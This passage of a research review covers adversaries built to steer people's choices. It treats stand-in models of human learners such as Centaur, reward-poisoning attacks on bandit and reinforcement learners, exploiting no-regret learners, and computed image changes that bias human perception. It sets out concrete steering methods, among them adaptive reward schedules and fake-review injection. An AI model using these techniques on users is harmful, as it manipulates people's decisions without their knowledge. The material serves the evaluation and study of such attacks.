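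Using a simple learning model reduces accuracy, as the comparison by Eckstein and colleagues showed. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, a recurrent network outperformed even Q-learning models tailored to the data, and it captured a mixture of processes that they missed. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) argued that the update rule, which makes a correction in fixed proportion to the surprise, may be too simple to describe how people learn.

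CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), the other model that Dan and Loewenstein used, is a richer set of rules. On some trials the simulated person explores by choosing at random, and on others repeats the last choice out of inertia. If the person has just chosen the same option twice in a row and the outcomes differed, they may follow the trend, staying after a rise and switching after a fall. Otherwise they recall earlier trials that followed the same run of recent outcomes, and pick the option that did better on average in those trials.

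The contingent average lets CATIE detect patterns that Q-learning cannot. Suppose someone picks A four times and gets a reward, nothing, a reward, nothing. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting estimate of zero, a Q-learner then estimates the value of A at 0.31. A person using contingent averages recalls that the last time A gave nothing, the next choice of A gave a reward, and so expects a reward.

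An adversary can only find weaknesses that its stand-in has. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote an adaptive schedule by hand, without fitting a model, on the hunch that people are drawn to regularity. The schedule reached a target share of 69.8% on people, about the same as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues. As Shani-Narkiss and colleagues concede, the result doesn't prove that regularity was the reason, but it suggests that models based only on reward leave something out. A search that runs on plain Q-learning cannot reveal that a pattern is attractive in itself.

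### Large pretrained models

A third option is to start with a language model already trained on a great deal of text about people. The best-known example is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data included more than ten million choices from 60,092 participants. The training added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on one graphics processor.

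Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the choices of a tenth of the participants, whom they had left out of its training. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for the unmodified Llama. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and the specialised models assigned about 57%. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

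Centaur also did well on some tasks it had not seen. On a task with three options, its loss was 0.42, while the specialised model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 of guessing. This flexibility makes Centaur very attractive to an adversary, because it accepts any experiment that someone can describe in words, whereas the network of Dezfouli and colleagues has to be trained again for every new task.

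Predicting the next choice is only the tracking job, and a model can do it well without responding to rewards as the person does. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately bad model that repeats the previous choice most of the time. If someone picks A for 55 trials, notices that B now pays better, and picks B for the remaining 45, the model predicts a repeat every time and is right on 98 of the 99 trials that have a predecessor. But when it makes its own choices, it ignores rewards, so an adversary that trained against it would find that no reward schedule works better than any other.

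Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices. In one task, the first option paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it chose for itself, it switched only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never switched. Llama behaved more like the learner that had generated the data. That learner was simulated, so this comparison is stronger evidence that Centaur fails to react to reward than that it differs from people.

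The result from Namazova and colleagues' second task is harder to dismiss, because the task used human data and Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on it. People in this task explore more when they have six choices ahead of them than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices remaining did not have its usual effect on how often Centaur picked the better option. A model can evidently match people's total score without matching how their choices change during a session, and an adversary that plans 100 trials ahead needs to predict those changes.

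Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what Centaur bases its predictions on. In the four tasks on which it had done best, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they left only the sequence of choices, with no instructions or rewards, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial regularities, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But it predicted best with the full text, so it does use the context to some extent. An outside expert interviewed for Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought the result shifts the burden of proof without refuting the approach.

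This criticism is more serious for an adversary, who controls the stimuli and rewards, than for a psychologist who only wants good predictions. If much of the stand-in's accuracy comes from the person's own habits, its accuracy score is weak evidence of how well it predicts the effect of changing a reward.

Two other objections to Centaur matter less here, because an adversary needs to predict behaviour but not to explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead in a two-step task, but accepts that it reproduces the spread of strategies found among people. Critics in an article by O'Grady (2025) point to Centaur's recall of implausibly long strings of digits and its superhuman reaction times. This objection matters more,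 because an adversary might well exploit people's forgetting, and it cannot learn to do so from a model that doesn't forget.

The most encouraging evidence for Centaur as a substitute comes from Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They had AI agents design experiments on how people choose between two products, run them on Centaur alone, and revise their theories over 25 rounds. The researchers then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for a classic rule of thumb, which is to choose using only the most reliable feature that differs between the products. Theories that the same agents had developed from those ten experiments with people were only slightly more accurate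 than the better Centaur-based theory.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that an imperfect simulator was good enough because it only had to be right about the differences between rival theories, not about every choice. They add that it probably helped that the task resembled Centaur's training data, gave participants no feedback, and had independent trials. The reward task gives feedback on every trial, and its trials depend on each other by design. Their success therefore supports using Centaur for an attack made of separate stimuli more than for one made of a long sequence.

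Researchers can also skip the training and ask a language model to play a participant. They supply the instructions, add each choice and its outcome to the text, and ask for the next choice. This needs no human data, and it works for conversations, where a list of ten numbers could hardly represent what a person has read. In tests by Binz and colleagues, unmodified Llama predicted choices nearly as well as the specialised models, and in tests by Namazova and colleagues, its switching behaviour was more natural than the specialised model's. However, Binz and colleagues note that many language models lack the human habit of exploring unfamiliar options. Both teams used a Llama model from 2024. Newer models may be better or worse at imitating people, since greater capability is not obviously an advantage when the task is to make the mistakes people make.

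### From the stand-in to the person

The main test of a stand-in is whether an attack built on it works on someone else. Dezfouli and colleagues built two closed-loop adversaries for the reward task, one using a learner model fitted to people and the other using one fitted to simulated Q-learners. They then ran the adversaries against various opponents.

| Adversary built on | Played against | Target share |
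|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to Q-learners | The same model | 73.8% |
| Model fitted to Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model fitted to Q-learners | Model fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Model fitted to people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model fitted to people | People | 70% |
| Model fitted to people | Model fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |

Against Q-learners, the attack worked almost as well on the real target as on the model. The adversary had no information that its target was a Q-learner, so the method works when the network can capture the target's behaviour. With people, the target share was 6.4 percentage points lower than with the model, so the attack kept about three quarters of its effect above the 50% baseline (20 points out of 26.4). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the loss may come from differences between the volunteers who supplied the training data and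 those who faced the adversary.

The attacks did much worse against a kind of learner they were not built for. The Q-learning adversary kept about a third of its effect against the model of people, and the adversary built for the model of people kept about a fifth of its effect against the model of Q-learners. The two adversaries had developed different strategies, each dependent on the behavior of its own target. Neither test involved actual people, so the 58.1% is a prediction of what the Q-learning adversary would achieve on them.

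Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better than that, probably because the networks have similar designs and training data and do the same task. Networks differ much more from people than from each other. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* tested networks and people with very small pixel changes and a choice between two labels, where chance is 50%. In a black-box attack, a network's preference matched the attacker's goal 85.3% of the time, while people's choices matched it 52% of the time.

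The reward adversary kept most of its effect on people, while the image attack kept about 2 points out of 35. These results don't show that people resist images better than rewards, because the attacks had quite different budgets. The difference between the stand-ins also matters. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted theirs to people doing the task under attack, whereas image classifiers normally learn from labelled pictures rather than records of people's mistakes.

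### Where the data run out

A stand-in that predicts ordinary play well can still give the adversary wrong predictions about unusual situations, which the adversary seeks out because they may produce large effects. Researchers who train agents on recorded data use the term "extrapolation error" for a model's mistakes in situations its data do not cover.

The search makes the problem worse because it favours options whose effect the model overestimates. Suppose an adversary compares 1,000 reward schedules that would each actually produce a target share of 60%, and the stand-in's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest prediction will be close to 70%. The adversary picks that schedule, but it still produces 60% with real people. Running more simulations doesn't help, because each one repeats the model's error.

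The most visible symptom of extrapolation error is a gap between the target share in simulation and the target share on people. The 6.4 points above may include some of this error, but a difference between the two groups of volunteers would produce the same kind of gap. Experimenters can check more specifically by computing the model's loss separately for ordinary sessions and for sessions with the adversary. If the loss is 0.5 in ordinary sessions and 0.8 with the adversary, the model predicted worse than a coin toss in the situations where the adversary relied on it. Experimenters can also fit several stand-ins to different portions of the data. Where the stand-ins disagree about the next choice, the data probably don't determine the answer, and experimenters can make the adversary avoid those situations.

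Keeping the network small, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, limits the problem but doesn't remove it. They also describe a more direct remedy, in which the experimenter tests the attack on people, adds their responses to the data, retrains the learner model, builds a new adversary and repeats the cycle until the attack works. Each round adds data on situations that the previous model's training data didn't cover, including the reactions of people who have begun to suspect something. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that the process will often converge, but they did not run it.

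Each round also needs new volunteers, because facing one version of the attack changes how people respond to the next. Jagadish and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for building theories, which is to start with the simulator and switch to people once the experiments move away from its training data or the rival theories begin to make similar predictions. An adversary meets the first condition quickly, because it often succeeds by using stimuli unlike the training data.

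A failed attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the model of the person may have been poor. Suppose an evaluator has only a Q-learning model, and the best adversary built for it gets people to choose the target 58% of the time. The evaluator might report that people in this task are hard to steer, even though an adversary with a better model got 70% under the same budget. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because people who choose the target 70% of the time have been steered even if the model was poor.

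An evaluator who reports that an adversary failed should also report how it did against its own stand-in. If it reached 76% there and 52% on people, the stand-in is the most likely cause. If it did badly against both, the search may have been weak, the budget too small, or the stand-in too unresponsive to the stimuli, as the repetition model is. Trying a second attack that doesn't rely on the same model helps to separate these cases. That attack can be simple, like the schedule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote by hand.

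## Finding the worst sequence of stimuli

An adversary with a good stand-in model still has to find a sequence of stimuli that works, and there are too many sequences to try them all. In the reward task, Dan and Loewenstein count about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules that give each option exactly 25 rewards in 100 trials. An adaptive schedule is even harder to find because it has to specify what to do after every possible history of choices.

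The usual approach is to treat the control problem described earlier as a series of decisions, one per trial. For a Q-learner in the reward task, the state s is five numbers: the estimates Q_A and Q_B, the rewards left for each option, and the trials left. The adversary has four actions, since it can put a reward on A, on B, on both or on neither. The budget rules out some actions. For example, if ten trials and ten of B's rewards are left, the adversary must put a reward on B in every remaining trial.

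The value V(s) of a state is the number of A choices the adversary can expect from then on if it plays as well as possible:

V(s) = P(A) + max over the permitted actions of [ average of V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the average runs over the choices the person might make. P(A) stands outside the maximum because the person picks an option before learning where the rewards were. An action can't affect the choice on its own trial, so its whole benefit comes later.

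The adversary can in principle solve this equation backwards from the last trial, but the estimates can take far too many values for a complete table. Dan and Loewenstein instead trained a deep neural network to choose the next trial's rewards based on past choices and rewards.

### The cost of looking one step ahead

A greedy adversary considers only the person's next choice. For that choice, a reward on A can only help and a reward on B can only hurt. It therefore assigns all of A's rewards to the first 25 trials and delays B's until the last 25, when the budget requires them. Dan and Loewenstein tested this rule-of-thumb schedule, and it reached a target share of only 55%.

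The earlier worked example, with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5, shows what goes wrong. By the end of A's run of rewards, Q_A is close to 1 and the person picks A 99% of the time. The later rewards in that run have almost no effect, because raising Q_A from 0.90 to 0.93 raises the chance of A only from 98.9% to 99.1%. Each unrewarded choice of A then multiplies Q_A by 0.7. The chance of A falls to 70% after five such choices and 54% after ten, so the person is nearly indifferent between A and B for much of the middle of the session. When B starts to give rewards, the first one raises Q_B to 0.3 and cuts the chance of A to about 18%.

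A patient adversary spreads the rewards out. Suppose A gives a reward on every fourth trial and the person keeps picking it. Q_A then settles into a cycle of 0.39, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.14, and the chance of choosing A cycles through 88%, 80%, 72% and 66%, averaging 77%. The adversary can put each of B's rewards on the trial right after one of A's, when the person has only a 12% chance of choosing B. The person would then receive about 3 of B's 25 rewards.

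Real sessions go less smoothly. On trials when A gives the reward, the person in this cycle has a 34% chance of picking B and missing it. And when the person does find one of B's rewards, Q_B stays at 0.3 until they try B again, because the model updates only the chosen option.

Greedy attacks on machines fail for similar reasons. In 2019 experiments on online data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues attacked a program that sorts incoming numbers into two clusters and keeps a running estimate of each cluster's centre. The attacker altered the numbers to drag the estimates away from the true centres. It tried to minimise a score that combined the distance from its goal with the size of its alterations, and that counted later steps slightly less than earlier ones. Over 500 steps, the score was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy one. Planning 100 steps ahead cut it to 1,265, close to the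 1,256 of an attacker that knew all the future data.

The planned attack made large changes at the start and small ones later. In several tests on a different learner, the attack's running cost rose above the cost of doing nothing during the first 50 rounds, then began to fall. An attacker that looked only 20 steps ahead behaved partly like the greedy one.

A person may leave before the adversary gets the later benefit of such a choice. If 2% of people quit after each trial, only 36% remain after 50 trials. To account for quitting, the adversary can multiply V(s′) in the equation above by the probability that the person stays. The more likely people are to leave, the more the best plan resembles the greedy one.

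### What the last response is worth

Suppose both estimates are zero and the adversary puts a reward on A on the first trial. Half of all people pick A and find it. As before, they are then 82% likely to pick A again, so only 18% of them would find a reward on B on the second trial. The other half pick B and find nothing, so both of their estimates stay at zero and 50% of them would find the reward on B. A fixed schedule has to treat the two groups alike, so if it puts the second reward on B, 34% of all people would find it.

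The adversary could wait one more trial, with rewards on A on the first two trials and a reward on B on the third.

| Choices on trials 1 and 2 | Share of people | Q_A | Chance of finding B's reward on trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 41% | 0.51 | 7% |
| A once, B once | 34% | 0.30 | 18% |
| B both times | 25% | 0 | 50% |

Overall, 22% of people would find B's reward. More than half of them would come from the quarter who picked B twice, and only 12% of everyone else would find it. An adversary that sees the choices can hold back B's reward from the people who picked B twice and give them more rewards on A first.

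The calculation requires the right learning rate as well as the right rule. If the person's rate is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the first reward on A raises the chance of picking A to 56%. When the adversary assigns B's reward, the risk that the person picks B is then 44% instead of the 18% the adversary expected.

Over a full session in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, optimising a fixed schedule gained nine percentage points over the rule of thumb, and adapting the schedule to the learner's choices gained another six. Both gains disappeared when the optimisation used the wrong model of how the learner chooses.

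### Steering a learner at little cost

The reward task assigns 25 rewards to each option, so a competent learner has no reason to prefer either. The adversary therefore has to exploit the particular way its target learns. An adversary that can make one option more rewarding has an easier job, and computer scientists have proved how little it needs to intervene.

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) place an attacker between the options and a learning algorithm. The attacker doesn't know the average rewards either, but after each choice it sees the option picked and the reward, and may subtract any amount before passing the reward on. Jun, Li and colleagues prove that the attacker can make the learner pick an inferior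 target option in nearly all of T rounds, with the share of exceptions approaching zero as T grows, while the total amount subtracted grows only as log T.

One of the learners they attack, called ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average reward so far, but sometimes explores by choosing at random. The attacker doesn't change the target's rewards. When the learner picks another option, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that option's average below the target's by a safety margin, which allows for random errors in the averages. The target then always looks best, so the learner picks other options only when it explores. If the probability of exploring on round t is proportional to 1/t, the number of exploratory choices grows as log T, and so does the total amount the attacker subtracts. Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the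 attacker would then have to change the reward every time the learner picked the target.

In a simulation, a learner chose between two options for 10,000 rounds and explored with probability 1/t in round t, so exploration should have led it to pick each option about five times. It picked the inferior option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack.

Jun and colleagues also attack UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the learner has rarely tried, but it grows so slowly with time that one large subtraction from an option's reward early on can keep the learner from picking that option again for a very long time. In ten million simulated rounds, the attacked learner picked something other than the target only twice. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*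 (Zuo, 2020) reduces the total change to the rewards to roughly √(log T) and proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. It also proves that attacking ε-greedy with the same fading exploration requires a total change of order log T.

People probably don't meet the conditions that let an attacker interfere so little. Even the simple Q-learner breaks two of them. First, its exploration never fades. With β = 5, it picks B at least 0.67% of the time, even when A is always rewarded and B never is. In 10,000 rounds, it would choose B about 67 times instead of 5, and that number grows in proportion to T. Second, the Q-learner forgets. An outcome's weight falls to 3% of its original value after ten more choices of the same option, whereas the learners in Jun and colleagues' paper weigh all outcomes equally. An attacker would therefore have to keep interfering. This hardly matters over 100 trials,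 but it would for an app that someone uses for years.

Suspicion is a bigger problem for the attacker. Jun and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't know it is under attack, and they don't limit how much the attacker can subtract from a single reward. Against UCB, the attack makes its largest changes near the beginning. A person may well become suspicious if their favourite option suddenly gives a far smaller reward than it ever has.

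Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, make the attacker more realistic. They point out that nobody can overwrite the ratings that thousands of real customers give to restaurants, but someone can register fake accounts. Their attacker can only add fake records with values in the normal range, such as one to five stars. It can add them for any option, not only the one the learner has just picked.

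The attack still works, and the number of ratings the attacker must add becomes negligible relative to T. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has tried a rival option a number of times proportional to log T, then adds enough minimum ratings to pull the rival's average clearly below the target's. Zeng and colleagues prove that the learner then doesn't choose the rival for a time that grows exponentially with the number of ratings recorded for it. Their proof requires the lowest permitted rating to be well below the target's true average, so it doesn't cover promoting an option whose true average is one star.

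For a person, the fake records would be invented reviews or stories about other people's experiences. The theorem assumes that the learner gives these records the same weight as its own experience, which someone who distrusts online reviews would not do.

These attacks also depend on knowing something about how the learner explores. The attack in Xu and Singh (2023), *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumes no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the learner's action differs from the target action, and in environments with a continuous range of actions the penalty grows with the difference.

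They assume only that the learner is competent, meaning that it takes nearly the best actions most of the time in the altered environment. If its average distance from the best action is at most δ (on a scale from 0 to 1), except with probability p, the total cost over T steps is at most

(δ + p) × T × Δ,

where Δ is the largest penalty. With δ + p = 0.05, penalties of at most 1 and 1,000 steps, the attacker subtracts at most 50 in total.

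This attacker succeeds without a model of the learner, whereas Dan and Loewenstein's schedules failed when they were built on the wrong model. The two results differ because the adversaries had different budgets. Penalising everything except A makes A the better option, and any competent learner will find it. When A and B must be rewarded equally often, a competent learner has no reason to prefer either, so the adversary needs to know the learner's quirks. An evaluator should therefore not be reassured by a poor stand-in model if the adversary can change which option is actually better.

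### When choices lead to new situations

In a bandit, every round offers the same choice, but in other settings a choice also determines what comes next, as when a link opens a new page. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a Q-learner, which estimates the total reward that follows from each action in each state, counting the reward at each step γ times as much as the one before. The attacker sees all the estimates and may change each reward by at most Δ. It tries to make the learner prefer certain actions in certain states in as few steps as possible.

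Whether the attack can work at all depends on Δ. Changing every reward by Δ shifts an estimate in the long run by at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ).

If the best action in every state leads the next-best by more than twice this amount, the attacker can't reverse their order. In the main example, the learner walks along a row of five positions towards a goal that gives a reward of 1, and it loses 0.1 with each move. The attacker wants it to bump into the wall at the other end. Zhang, Ma and colleagues calculate that the attack must eventually fail if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.132. Between these values, the theorems don't determine whether the attack can succeed, though attacks with Δ = 0.1 worked in their experiments.

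The same arithmetic suggests a rough test for people. Suppose someone repeatedly makes a choice that has no later consequences, so that γ = 0, and an adversary can't change a payoff by more than 10 cents without arousing suspicion. If one option is better by more than 20 cents, the adversary shouldn't be able to make the person learn to prefer another. But the theorem assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero. With a fixed rate of 0.3 and noisy payoffs, a run of low payoffs can make the better option look worse, and an adversary can add to this effect.

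The paper's best-known result concerns speed. A non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to change the reward for each action in each state, then has to wait for the learner to reach every state that matters by chance. If the learner moves at random 10% of the time, with left and right equally likely, it has a 5% chance of taking a step against its current preference. The chance of four such steps in a row is 1 in 160,000, and each additional step makes the run 20 times less likely.

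The adaptive attack steers the learner to one target state at a time by rewarding moves towards it, beginning with the target state farthest from the learner's starting point. Once the learner prefers the desired action there, the attack goes on to the next target state without undoing the earlier changes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that the number of steps this attack needs grows polynomially with the number of states, while their bound for the non-adaptive attack grows exponentially.

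Their experiments agree with the theory. Both kinds of attack had the same generous limit on reward changes. As the row grew from 3 to 12 positions, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

The exponential bound is an upper limit on the number of steps one non-adaptive attack needs, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. The polynomial bound requires a large Δ and a number of target states no greater than about the logarithm of the total number of states. With Δ = 0.1 on the five-position row, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also report 30 steps for an adaptive attack on that row and 9,430 for a non-adaptive one, but the limit on Δ was 1 for the adaptive attack and 0.2 for the non-adaptive one, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting.

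In the reward task, the person faces the same two options on every trial, so the adversary never has to bring them to a particular point before influencing them. This may be why adapting added only six points. The advantage could be much larger in a game, on a website with many pages or in a long conversation, where the adversary may have to do this. However, it would have to infer the person's preferences from their behaviour, while the attacker in the theorem reads them directly. The person could also leave halfway, unlike the learner on the row.

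Some environments are hard to attack even for a well-informed attacker. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for environments in which rewards and movements between states depend linearly on features of the actions. The attacker looks for altered rewards that stay the same for the target actions but make every alternative look worse by some positive margin. If such rewards exist, the attacker can steer any learner whose average loss relative to the best policy shrinks to zero, with a total amount of tampering that becomes negligible relative to T. If they don't, at least one standard learner can't be steered unless the tampering grows in proportion to T.

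If a learner chooses among small, medium and large portions and assumes that satisfaction rises or falls in proportion to size, the attacker can't teach it to prefer medium, because no reward rule of that form makes medium the best choice. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked their test on simulated environments from three control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. The attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the environments that the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust.

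People also generalise from one option to another, so they may have similar protection. But the proof covers only learners that never change their assumption about how rewards work. A diner who keeps enjoying medium portions more than expected will probably drop the idea that bigger is better.

### Playing against a no-regret learner

An adversary can also exploit a learner in a repeated game through its own choice of moves, without tampering with any rewards. For example, a seller can set prices to exploit a buyer that is learning how to bid. Theorists measure such a learner by its regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over the whole game than the learner did. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

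Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value V, the most it could earn per round by announcing its strategy, which may be random, and letting the learner choose the best response. Under mild conditions, the exploiter can get essentially V from any no-regret learner by playing that strategy on every round, and it can get more than V against many common learning algorithms.

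In their example, the learner has three actions. Each cell below gives the exploiter's payoff, then the learner's, and 0.01 stands in for a small positive number in the original.

| Exploiter plays | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the exploiter announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner picks Middle and the exploiter loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the exploiter more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

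Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The exploiter plays Top for the first 500. Left builds up 5 points, Right stays at 0, and Middle falls to −500. The learner picks Left, and the exploiter earns roughly nothing. Then the exploiter switches to Bottom. Left loses its small lead within about five rounds, and the learner switches to Right, whose total is 0, because Middle's total takes all 500 remaining rounds to return to 0. The exploiter earns 2 on each of the last 495 or so rounds, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

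The learner has almost no regret, because it earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. But switching to Middle would have earned it 1 on each of the later rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works against every "mean-based" learner, one that rarely picks an action whose total is clearly behind another's. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes such failures to the memory built into these algorithms.

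People tend to forget, which protects them from this trick, at least if they can see the payoff every action would have given. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 that always picks the action with the highest estimate would choose Right for one round after the switch and then move to Middle. If it learns only from the payoffs of its own choices, as in the reward task, its estimate for Middle stays low until it tries Middle again, so the exploiter could profit for much longer.

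Fast learning has its own cost. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) considers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an exploiter that knows exactly how the learner updates. For a broad family of no-regret algorithms with step size η, the exploiter can force a regret of at least the larger of

C₁/η and C₂ηT,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. A small η makes the first term large, and a large η makes the second term large. An algorithm can balance them by using a smaller step size in longer games. People are unlikely to set their learning rate according to how long an adversary plans to play.

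A learner with low swap regret, which is a stronger requirement than low ordinary regret, limits what the exploiter can gain. For each action, swap regret compares what the learner earned on the rounds when it picked that action with what the best replacement would have earned on those rounds. In the example, Middle would have earned about 495 points more than Right on the rounds when the learner picked Right, so the learner has high swap regret despite having almost no ordinary regret.

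Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter can't average more than V in the long run against a learner whose swap regret becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds, T. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the exploiter's moves amount to a mixed strategy, and low swap regret means the learner's action was close to the best response to that strategy. By definition, V is the most the exploiter can earn from any strategy when the learner best-responds, so the exploiter can't average more than V in any group, or overall.

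When the learner has only two actions, low regret guarantees low swap regret, because the only replacement for an action is the other one. The theorem still doesn't apply to the Q-learner in the reward task, which keeps choosing an inferior option some fraction of the time, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

The cap also has exceptions that matter for people. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the exploiter's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and low swap regret isn't enough in games with private information or several moves in sequence. A sales conversation has both of these features. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) shows that learners can't guarantee low swap regret in games with budgets, but it constructs a different learner that still gives the exploiter no long-run advantage.

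Experimenters could measure people's swap regret directly, since they know what reward every option would have given. In the reward task, they would count the rewards assigned to A and to B on the trials where someone picked A. If B had many more, the adversary has been assigning rewards to B when the person was likely to pick A.

The option to leave would change these games too. Suppose the learner in the example could leave at any point and earn 0.02 per round elsewhere. Left yields only 0.01 during the first half, so the learner would soon leave, and the exploiter would never reach the profitable second half. The exploiter would have to offer more at the start to keep the learner playing.

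Even with a perfect model of the learner, finding the best plan can be computationally infeasible. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem for mean-based learners to steering the running totals of the learner's actions, but left open how to solve it. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that no efficient algorithm finds the exploiter's best strategy in general games.

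Practical searches can also miss attacks that exist. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tried a standard deep reinforcement learning method on four small attack problems. It never got the learner to take all the target actions when it started from scratch, but it succeeded when it started from their hand-designed attack. In one problem, it then needed about 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

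## Testing people with single altered images

The simplest attack on a person uses one altered picture. The adversary computes the change beforehand and gets no feedback, and the person has no time to learn or become suspicious. Several teams have tested whether small computed changes can mislead human vision as they mislead classifiers. Their results depend heavily on which network they used to compute the changes.

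### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. They computed each change against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does. They changed each pixel's brightness by up to 32 of the 255 steps. People could notice changes this large, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original object.

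The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise patterns that cuts visual processing short. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes after such a short glimpse even when the picture is unaltered, so a weak influence can show up in the error rate.

Altered pictures might cause errors only because the alteration makes them worse pictures. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the animal. The flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped changes fooled those networks on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the unflipped changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and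 machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimate this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" by up to 40 steps, and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the category the image had been altered towards more than half the time, and did the same when choosing between vegetables or between snake and spider. The bias was clear in their quick answers but not in their slow ones.

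Some of the effect may remain without a time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial changes and 8.9% with the control. They accept that changes this large may simply have hidden parts of the picture that people need.

### Smaller changes and longer looks

In their main experiments, participants looked at two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The changes were small, at 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because both versions showed the same object, participants couldn't choose just by recognizing it, so even a faint influence could affect their choice.

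About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, both versions showed a cat, one altered to look more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People agreed with the networks about 53% to 55% of the time, averaged over the four sizes. However, a change could make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture. In the second experiment, the photograph showed something else, and one version had a change towards "cat" while the other had the same change flipped left to right. People agreed with the networks about 55% to 57% of the time.

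The third experiment produced about the same agreement, and its result is harder to explain in other ways. The researchers altered one version of an image towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. People's answers about the same pair changed with the question, which a difference in picture quality can't explain. However, the question can sound like nonsense, since some participants had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

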